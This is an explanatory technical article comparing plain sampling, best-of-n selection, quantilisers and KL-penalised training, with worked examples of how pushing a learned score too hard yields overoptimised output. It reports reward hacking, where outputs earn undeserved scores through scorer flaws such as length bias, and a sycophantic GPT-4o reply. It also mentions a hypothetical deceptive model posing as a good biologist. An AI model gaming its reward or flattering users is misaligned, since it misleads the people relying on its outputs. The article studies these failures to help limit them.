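# Sampling, best-of-n selection and penalised optimisation: which gives reasonable outputs as the score is pushed harder

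## The procedures compared and what counts as a reasonable output

A generative model is a program trained on many examples of something, such as sentences, photographs or protein sequences, to produce new examples of the same kind. By default, it produces typical examples, with good and bad in roughly the same proportions as in its training data. Developers who want better outputs usually add a second program that gives each output a numerical score, then use the scores either to choose among the model's outputs or to change the model. The score only estimates what the developers want. Raising it helps at first, but past some point, raising it further can produce outputs that score very highly and are useless. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Where that point lies depends partly on the procedure used to raise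 the score. This question arises for text and proteins, and it was central to a 2022 dispute about generated faces.

### Base model, scorer and true quality

Summarising forum posts is a convenient example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to imitate the short summaries, of at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), that Reddit users had written for their own posts. A trained generative model like this one, before anyone applies a score, is called a *base model*. For a given post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary, and these probabilities make up the *base distribution*.

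The researchers wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who will never read it. How well a summary does this is its *true quality*, and measuring it requires human judgement. They therefore showed paid labellers pairs of summaries and trained a second model to predict which one each labeller preferred. This model is the *scorer*, the classifier or learned function that rates an output and is used in place of true quality. A scorer trained on human comparisons is usually called a *reward model*. The researchers' reward model gives each summary a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. A one-point lead therefore means a predicted chance of about 73% that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary.

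The scorer was good but biased towards length. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model rated the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. Where human editors had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model rated the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Any procedure that selects or trains for a higher score from such a scorer will tend to lengthen summaries whether or not the extra words help. The models trained against it did write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage that the larger of these models had over pure imitation.

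### Four procedures

*Plain sampling* draws one output from the base distribution and returns it. The scorer plays no part, so there is nothing to exploit and the output stays ordinary. It also carries over the base model's faults, because imitation training rewards a model for putting probability on every human example, including poor ones, and penalises an invented fact no more than an odd choice of synonym. One of the posts summarised in Stiennon and colleagues' study came from a worker who had been left off the week's schedule, and the larger imitation model's summary was readable but falsely said she had been scheduled for the wrong week. Labellers gave that model's summaries the top overall mark 20% of the time, close to the 23% for the human summaries it had learned from. The 20% probably overstates the quality of plain sampling a little, because the evaluation took the most probable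 token at each step, which Stiennon and colleagues had found to work better than looser sampling. Drawing more samples does not help, because every draw has the same expected quality.

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the base model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no further training, and Stiennon and colleagues describe it as a mildly optimised version of the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the scorer in this procedure as a reranker. The review also warns that with a flawed reward model, picking the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking, where outputs earn high scores they don't deserve.

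Training on a *KL-penalised objective* changes the model itself. Write p for the base distribution, π for the distribution of the model in training, and r(x) for the score of output x. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

the expected score minus a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from p. A large β keeps the model close to the base; a small one lets it chase the score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the exact optimum, the *tilted distribution*: multiply each output's base probability by exp(r(x)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates it. Best-of-n can approximate it too, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points to a line of theoretical work on how well. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds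 for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the two come close as n grows if scores are bounded and some regularity assumptions hold.

*Single-output search* looks for the one output x that maximises r(x) + λ · log p(x), the score plus a weight λ times the log of the output's base probability. It returns that output every time.

People use the phrase "optimising a penalised objective" for both KL-penalised training and single-output search, which causes much confusion, because both reward score and penalise improbable outputs. Their objectives differ by one term. Expanding the KL divergence turns the training objective into the average of r(x) + β · log p(x), plus β times the entropy of π, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Without the entropy term, the optimal π would put all its probability on the output with the highest r(x) + β · log p(x), which is the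 output that single-output search finds when λ equals β. The entropy term keeps the optimum spread out, so a large family of ordinary summaries keeps its combined probability even though each summary is improbable by itself. A search compares outputs one at a time, so the size of the family makes no difference to its result.

Korbak and colleagues point out that training on expected score with no penalty also collapses onto the top-scoring output. This would happen even with a perfect scorer, so the collapse doesn't depend on the scorer's mistakes.

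### Two tests and two ways to fail

An output counts as *reasonable* here if it is the kind of thing the base model would produce and its true quality is acceptable. The worker's false summary is not reasonable, because it meets only the first condition.

The first test, whether an output is the kind of thing the base model would produce, is worth keeping mostly because true quality is hard to check, while distance from the base model is an easily measured warning sign. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) builds a selection method on the intuition that outputs unlikely under the base model are more prone to reward hacking. However, the test also rejects a brilliant summary written in a manner the base model almost never uses. "The kind of thing the base model would produce" means typical, which is not the same as most probable. Korbak and colleagues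 note that a language model's single most likely output is often of poor quality, and Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, which searches for high-probability text, can lead to repetition.

As the score is pushed harder, outputs go wrong in two ways that need different checks. One is gibberish. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical review of the same title), lists repeated text, switches of language and floods of special characters among the signs of a model pushed too far. The other is fluent output that scores high because of a feature the scorer overrates, which a check of the grammar would not catch. Lambert's examples include answers that are long and confident without being more helpful, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. After an update in April 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o model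 told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful.

Any reader can spot gibberish, and a program that checks the output's probability under the base model usually can too, although it may miss repetitive text, whose probability can be high. Such a program also misses fluent text that games the score. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often the imitation model's log-probability agreed with human choices between two summaries written by their score-trained models. Agreement fell to 50% or below, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with the human choices 62% of the time. Detecting fluent gaming requires people or a second scorer that nobody has optimised against.

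Some outputs fall between the two. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained a model too hard against an early reward model, it summarised a post from a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of other posts followed nearly the same template, in which somebody stubbornly did something despite a reasonable compromise, with a plea for help at the end. The summaries were long, ugly and formulaic, but they kept the gist of each post. At the strongest settings, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This pattern, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, is usually called *overoptimisation*, whether or not the output is gibberish.

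### Measuring the pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a procedure pushes the score up, and there are three common ways to measure it. The simplest is n, the number of samples in best-of-n, which is exact and easy to understand but does not apply to a trained model.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) applies more widely. To compute it, take each possible outcome, divide its new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The unit is the *nat*. Suppose a base model ends 10% of its summaries with a plea for advice and 90% without one, and training moves this to 50% each. The divergence is

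0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

If training goes on until every summary ends with a plea, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping the even split and the base model's 10/90 split gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, which is one reason why, as Lambert notes, KL is not a true distance even though practitioners call it one. In the order used for the penalty, the divergence is large when the new model puts much probability where the base model has little.

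The third measure is the score reached. It applies to every procedure, including single-output search, but it depends on the units of one scorer, and the reliability of that score is in doubt.

These measures are not directly comparable. In Stiennon and colleagues' runs, best-of-8 was 1.2 nats from the base model and best-of-512 only 5.2, while the two final models trained on the penalised objective were 14 and 18 nats away. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, on tasks such as summarisation, training could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

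Which procedure looks safer can depend on what the comparison holds equal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method normally used to raise a model's score. Best-of-n both improved and overoptimised at a lower KL, so at a large enough KL it looks more dangerous. At equal score the two looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning at first showed a larger gap between score and true quality, then reached a higher peak of true quality. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at a given average reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good, although the trained model was farther from the base.

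Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare different methods. Training can shift a model in directions unrelated to the score, and every such shift adds to the KL, while a small, well-aimed shift can change behaviour a great deal and add very few nats. OpenAI summarises this as "not all nats are equal". The problem is worse for single-output search. If a procedure always returns the same output, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that output's base probability. Always returning a 40-token summary in which each token had a probability of 0.2 gives a KL of about 64 nats, even though there may be nothing odd about the summary. KL combines lost variety and strangeness in one figure, but only strangeness affects whether an output is reasonable.

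### A four-output example

The procedures are easier to compare in an example simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the base model can produce only four summaries of one post.

| Output | Base probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 |

A is dull, B is better and C is good, and the scorer rates all three correctly. The base model writes D once in a hundred tries, and D scores 10. D could be brilliant and deserve that score, or it could be nonsense that gets it through a flaw in the scorer. The table is the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only base probabilities and scores cannot distinguish them. D ranks one place above C but scores eight points higher, and procedures differ in whether the difference in rank or the difference in score affects them.

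Plain sampling returns D one time in a hundred in either version. This limits nonsense to 1% of outputs if D is nonsense, but it also misses D 99% of the time if D is brilliant. The average score is 0.78, and plain sampling has no setting to push it higher.

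## Selecting the best of n samples

Best-of-n draws n independent samples from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. If several tie, it picks one of them at random. Unlike plain sampling, it has a setting, n, that controls how hard the score is pushed. With n = 1 it is plain sampling. The base model never changes, so best-of-n can only return an output that the base model generated without using the score.

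### The n-fold limit

Best-of-n can only return an output that appears among its n draws. If the base model produces an output with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n × p. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. This limit holds for any scorer, even one built to pick the worst output available. It also applies to groups of outputs. If a base model writes nonsense of any kind once in 10,000 tries, best-of-10 returns nonsense at most once in 1,000.

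*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output x. Let F be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than x, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than x with probability F^n, and all score strictly lower with probability G^n. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns x with probability F^n − G^n.

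The worst case is a bad output that outscores everything else. Then F is 1 and G is 1 − p, so best-of-n returns the bad output whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below are for a bad output that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries.

| n | Chance of returning the bad output | Limit (n × p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
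| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

The risk grows gradually, almost in proportion to n until n gets close to 1/p. It is also easy to miss in testing. A developer who reads fifty outputs of best-of-100 has about a 60% chance of never seeing the bad output.

The n-fold limit is useful only against faults that are rare in the base model. Suppose that 10% of a model's summaries are padded and the scorer always ranks padded summaries above the rest. Best-of-16 then returns a padded summary 81% of the time, and the n-fold limit is no constraint because it comes to 160%. A competent base model seldom writes gibberish, but it often writes text that is too long, too confident or subtly wrong. Best-of-n with a modest n therefore keeps gibberish rare but protects much less against fluent text that the scorer overrates.

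### The four-output example

The four summaries in the example, A, B, C and D, have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 and scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The chance that one draw scores no higher than C is 0.99, and the chance that it scores lower is 0.80. Best-of-4 therefore returns C with probability 0.99⁴ − 0.80⁴, or 55%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| n | A | B | C | D | Average score |
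|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 35% | 55% | 3.9% | 1.84 |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 2.8% | 82% | 15% | 3.16 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% | 7.07 |

Even if D is nonsense, moderate selection is worthwhile, because the share of C, the best of the honest summaries, rises from 19% to a peak of about 82% near n = 15. After that, D displaces C while the average score keeps rising.

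These percentages don't depend on D's score being 10. The table's first five columns would stay the same if it were 2.1 or ten million, because best-of-n uses scores only to rank outputs. An error that puts D first therefore does the same harm whether it is tiny or huge. But if D is an excellent summary that deserves its 10, best-of-4 still finds it only 3.9% of the time.

### KL divergence and win rate

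The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from ranks alone. Arrange the base model's outputs in order of score and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If no single output has much probability, draws from the base model fall evenly along this line, while the best of n draws falls at position u with density n·u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio of new probability to old, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

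KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last column of the table below gives the *win rate*, the chance that an output of best-of-n outscores a fresh draw from the base model. Counting the fresh draw, there are n + 1 draws, each equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
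| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

Both formulas are exact if scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen and no single output has a noticeable probability. For a real model, whose outputs are separate strings of text, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formulas are upper bounds. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The KL formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is small. This usually holds for long answers, but for a question such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula is already loose at about n = 20. In the four-output example, the true divergences at n = 4, 16 and 100 are 0.56, 1.54 and 2.87 nats, while the formula gives 0.64, 1.84 and 3.62.

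Beirami and colleagues give an example in which best-of-n seems to stop changing before a rare output appears. A model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, best-of-n almost always selects the best of the four common outputs, and its KL divergence from the model levels off at about 1.4 nats. To somebody who stopped at n = 100, the procedure would appear to have finished changing. The divergence climbs again only as n approaches 10,000, when the rare output starts to appear among the samples, and it then approaches 9.2 nats.

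Best-of-n also comes close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive the optimum, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(c·u), where u is again the output's position in the ranking and c is a constant that sets the KL divergence. Best-of-n multiplies by n·u^(n−1) instead. At the same KL divergence, their win rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap is widest at n = 2.

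In that result, the same scorer picks the output and determines which output wins. If the scorer overrates padding, a padded summary counts as a win, so the near-optimality is evidence of true quality only if the scorer's ranking is right. A win rate also leaves out the size of each win. Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong target where scores have an absolute meaning and a large win should count for more than a small one.

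Experiments by Gui and colleagues suggest that selection changes a model's other habits less than training does. They tested a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, and treated an existing reward model as the true standard. Training a model to imitate best-of-n gave a win rate of about 85%. Two methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers could match this, but they nearly doubled the average length of a response to do so. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well, which is a further reason to distrust KL as a measure of how strange an output looks to a reader.

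### Yes/no classifiers

When a scorer only passes or fails each output, the natural procedure is to sample until one passes and return it. Unlike taking the highest score of n samples, this does not select more strongly as more samples are drawn. Suppose that 10% of a base model's outputs are good, and that the classifier passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. Then 9% of all draws are good and pass, while 4.5% are bad and pass. Two thirds of the outputs that pass are therefore good, however many draws it takes to get one, because each draw is independent of the failures before it.

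With these numbers, 13.5% of draws pass, so the procedure needs 7.4 draws on average. A bad output that passes becomes 7.4 times as likely as under the base model, however many draws a run takes. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 7.4, or 2.0 nats.

If the procedure must stop after n draws, extra draws only raise the chance that at least one output passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the overall success rate, counting it as a failure when nothing passes. The rate is the chance of at least one pass multiplied by the share of passing outputs that are good. In the example, it is 9% with one draw, 51% with ten and 63% with twenty. It never exceeds 66.7%, which is the share of passing outputs that are good.

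The choice between a pass mark and a maximum thus affects the results at large n. Iyengar shows that when a procedure returns the top-scoring output instead of a random passing one, its success rate moves towards the share of good outputs at the very top of the score range. This can be higher or lower than the share among all passing outputs, depending on which outputs earn extreme scores. In the four-output example, a classifier that passes only C and D returns C 95% of the time and D 5%, however long the sampling takes. As n grows, best-of-n returns D almost every time. The pass mark is far safer if D is nonsense, but loses most of the benefit if D is brilliant.

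The constant share applies to one task at a time. Over a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, it gets worse with more attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions to the short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark until one passed its unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. They then checked the passing programs against a much larger set of tests. The share of faulty programs among those that passed the unit tests rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks immediately and the later passes came mostly from hard ones.

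Suppose we use the classifier above on a set of tasks, half of them easy, with 50% of outputs good, and half hard, with 1% good. Among outputs that pass, 95% are good on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. With one attempt per task, most passes come from easy tasks, and 86% of all passes are good. With unlimited attempts, every task yields a pass, so half the passes come from hard tasks and only 55% of all passes are good.

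Where mistakes do a lot of harm, the best number of attempts can therefore be small even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a faulty program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted. When the harm was large enough, it was better to make no attempts. For some model families, the share of faulty programs rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts when the harm was small relative to the benefit. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those that passed, and in some comparisons a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by a strong model.

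Asking several classifiers to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a majority vote would have passed all of those. Voting can also lower the share of good answers among those passed, if it increases the number of wrong answers passed by a larger factor than the number of good ones.

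### Quantilisers

A pass mark that moves with the base model gives the *quantiliser*, a procedure from AI safety research that Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together make up a fraction q of the base model's probability, then samples one of them in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 this is plain sampling, and as q shrinks towards zero it gets closer to always returning the highest-scoring output that the base model can produce.

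Taylor wanted protection against costs that the score leaves out. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of output x. The base model's expected cost is the sum of p(x)·c(x) over all outputs. A quantiliser multiplies each p(x) by at most 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives bounds of 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Best-of-n multiplies each p(x) by at most n, so its expected cost is likewise at most n times the base model's.

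For a given limit on how many times more likely any output can become than under the base model, the quantiliser gets the highest expected score. With q = 1/4 in the four-output example, it keeps all of D and C and part of B, and returns D 4% of the time, C 76% and B 20%, for an average score of 2.12. Best-of-4 has the same fourfold limit but averages only 1.84, because it sometimes draws four dull summaries and has to return A. For a given KL divergence, however, best-of-n does better. When individual outputs are improbable, a quantiliser with q = 1/4 has a KL of 1.39 nats and a win rate of 87.5%, while best-of-10 wins 91% of the time at almost the same KL, 1.40 nats. The better choice depends on whether the main concern is hidden harm in the worst case or average drift from the base model.

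*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee requires that no output be much better than its score suggests, although outputs may be much worse. Suppose the base model produces one output with a hidden harm of 1,000 and another with a hidden benefit of 1,000, each 1% of the time. The two cancel on average, so the base model looks harmless. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 might keep the harmful output and drop the beneficial one, for an expected harm of 100. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain sampling keeps any guarantee.

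The guarantee is also useful only if the base model's own expected cost is small. An online essay, *when to use quantilization*, gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution comes from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they make often. This reason is weaker for a model trained on text from millions of strangers. Another essay, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, develops this objection with the example of a model asked to write as a capable and good biologist. Drawing more samples and selecting harder makes it more likely that the chosen text imitates a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive machine pretending to be a good biologist. Either is far from the ordinary human behaviour that made the base distribution seem safe. A commenter replied that quantilisers were meant only to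 be safer than systems that search for the maximum without a trusted distribution, not to make generative models safer. That seems right, but the quality of the base distribution remains the main question.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilises ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular disastrous sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base model. The same compounding occurs when best-of-n selects a text block by block. Beirami and colleagues note that this blockwise method generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with a tenth of the samples, but over k blocks the limit on how much more likely an output can become rises from n-fold to n^k-fold.

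Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the system's score differed from the real aim. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. The quantilisers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the score gamed it and did worse on the real aim than the quantilisers. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the strictest quantiliser (q = 0.01) was clearly better at hopping, but quantilisers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the assumption behind the guarantee. The small number of demonstrations may partly explain the weaker results, since the top tenth of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38.

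### Outputs that selection cannot reach

Selection takes a lot of compute for what it gains. Multiplying the number of samples by ten adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence, and every request requires generating all n samples. Training a model to imitate best-of-n, as Gui and colleagues did, means each request needs only one sample, but the n-fold limit then holds only as far as the imitation is accurate.

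Drawing more samples doesn't help much when good outputs are very rare. A million samples give a 63% chance of drawing an output that appears once in a million tries, and a perfect scorer would not improve those odds. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems that the model could solve but seldom did. An average success rate can hide such problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

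With enough attempts, at least one correct answer appears for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right. A better scorer could close much of that gap. Sampling from a second model as well would have a limited benefit, because Google's Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Best-of-n selection moves outputs much less far from the base model than training can. Stiennon and colleagues' two trained models were 14 and 18 nats from the base model. By the KL formula, best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples per summary to move 14 nats and nearly 180 million to move 18. These numbers overstate the difference in useful effect, because not all of the movement raises the score. But they do mean that training can make outputs common that the base model would hardly ever write, whether excellent summaries or nonsense.

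## Training a model to maximise the score minus a KL penalty

Best-of-n draws n samples for every request. Training moves the extra computation to the start. Developers change the base model until a single sample tends to score well, then sample from the changed model as usual. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the summaries from the larger score-trained model, against 20% for the imitation model. People preferred the summaries of a score-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size.

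Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. Training has no such limit, so the protection against nonsense has to come from the KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

With p for the base distribution, π for the model in training and r(x) for the score, the objective is again

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p).

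Let Z be the sum of p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and let p\*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. This p\* is the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · ln(p\*(x)/p(x)) + β · ln Z.

Substituting this into the objective makes p(x) cancel, which leaves

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals p\*, so the tilted distribution is the only one that maximises the objective. Some developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that this gives the same family of distributions, with a value of β for each cap.

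Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The base distribution is the prior (the initial probabilities), the factor exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior (the revised probabilities). On this reading, a developer defines a target by choosing p, r and β, and training is one way to approximate it. The target may be bad because the score misrepresents what people want, or training may miss a good target.

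The Bayesian reading also shows how heavily a small β weights the evidence. With β = 1, a one-point lead from Stiennon and colleagues' reward model multiplies the odds between two summaries by 2.7, which matches the odds the model gives that a human would prefer the higher-scoring one. With β = 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000. That would be the right update if ten independent judges had each supplied evidence that multiplied the odds by 2.7, but here the only evidence is one reward model's mild prediction.

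As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring output, because without a penalty, moving probability there from any lower-scoring output raises the average score. Korbak and colleagues accept that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. They still see value in keeping a full distribution, partly because it lets developers measure how uncertain the model is.

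They also argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because of reinforcement learning as such. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text. Another training method that approximates a target distribution gives comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

### The four-output example

The summaries A, B, C and D have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 and scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The table gives the exact tilted distribution for five values of β.

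| β | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 30% | 21% | 2.5% | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 41% | 30% | 23% | 6.0% | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| 2.7 | 29% | 25% | 23% | 23% | 3.04 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 5.46 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 99% | 9.89 | 4.49 |

At β = 2.7, the tilted distribution has almost the same KL divergence from the base model as best-of-4, which is at 0.56 nats. Best-of-4 returns D 3.9% of the time and has an average score of 1.84, while the tilted distribution returns D 23% of the time and averages 3.04. The base model writes C 19 times as often as D, but D scores eight points more, so the tilt raises the probability of D relative to C by a factor of exp(8/2.7), or about 19, and makes the two almost equally likely.

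If D's score of 10 is accurate, the tilted distribution is much better than best-of-4. If D is nonsense with a true quality of zero, and the other scores are right, average true quality is 0.68 for plain sampling, 1.45 for best-of-4 and 0.71 for the tilted distribution, which then barely improves on the base model. Adjusting β does not help much, because the share of C, the best honest summary, never rises above about 24%, whereas best-of-n takes it to 82%.

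The size of D's score now matters. With β still at 2.7, the tilted distribution returns D 2.2% of the time if D scores 3, 23% if it scores 10 and 93% if it scores 20. Best-of-4 returns D 3.9% of the time in all three cases.

The change from mostly honest summaries to mostly D is also fairly sudden. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that the KL divergence of a tilted distribution never falls as the penalty weakens. As 1/β increases, the divergence grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the scores under the tilted distribution. That variance is largest when the outputs are split about evenly between D and the rest, so lowering β from 2.7 to 2 adds more than a nat, while lowering it from 10 to 5 adds only 0.06. A developer who reduces the penalty in equal steps could see little change for several steps and then find D in half the outputs.

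### When best-of-n gives the same result

Gui and colleagues place best-of-n and KL-penalised optimisation in one family of procedures, which multiply an output's base probability by a weight that grows with its score. For the optimum under the KL penalty (the tilted distribution), the weight is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. For best-of-n, it is n·u^(n−1), where u is the output's position in the base model's ranking, from 0 to 1. The two procedures produce the same distribution when the scores make these weights equal.

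*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows exactly when best-of-n and the tilted model have the same distribution, for a single output with continuous scores. There must be a highest possible score, and the shortfall of a random base output from it must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). Base outputs then cluster just below the maximum, with a long tail of poor ones. The four-output example is nearly the reverse, with ordinary outputs clustered at the bottom and one far above them. In that example, best-of-4 and the tilted model at β = 2.7 are 0.43 nats apart, which is not much less than the distance of either from the base model.

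A normal (bell-shaped) distribution of scores lies between these cases. The tilted distribution then raises the average score by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, about 3.6 nats, the gain is 2.69 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100 itself. Korbak and colleagues mention that the average score grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of real training runs, and they say this still needs to be explained under the Bayesian view. Normally distributed scores would be one explanation.

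Scores can get closer to this well-behaved case when outputs are long. Yang and colleagues consider a simplified language model that draws each token independently, and a score that is the sum of separate, bounded scores for the tokens. Best-of-n uses n = exp(Δ) samples, where Δ is the KL limit for the tilted distribution and grows in proportion to the text's length. As the text gets longer, the KL divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero. Roughly, no single token can add enough to the score to create an output like D.

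Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided that the score is still a sum over local parts of the text. This removes one unrealistic assumption, but real reward models rate a whole answer, and one false sentence or flattering phrase can change how the rest of the answer is scored.

The theorem also has two practical limits. First, it concerns the difference per token, and even a gap of 0.01 nats per token would add up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Second, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 48-token summary needs about 120 samples and a 500-token answer needs about 5 × 10²¹.

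Yang and colleagues also tried randomly generated distributions and scores. The KL divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. These results are encouraging for typical scores, but random scores do not show what happens when somebody has found, or training has produced, an output with a badly inflated score.

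Other sampling methods come closer to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n outputs and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. The choice therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The method's KL divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the four-output example at β = 2.7, the paper's bound implies that about 50 samples are enough to come within 0.1 nats. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee. In the paper's three-output example, ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between score and KL until n is about 50.

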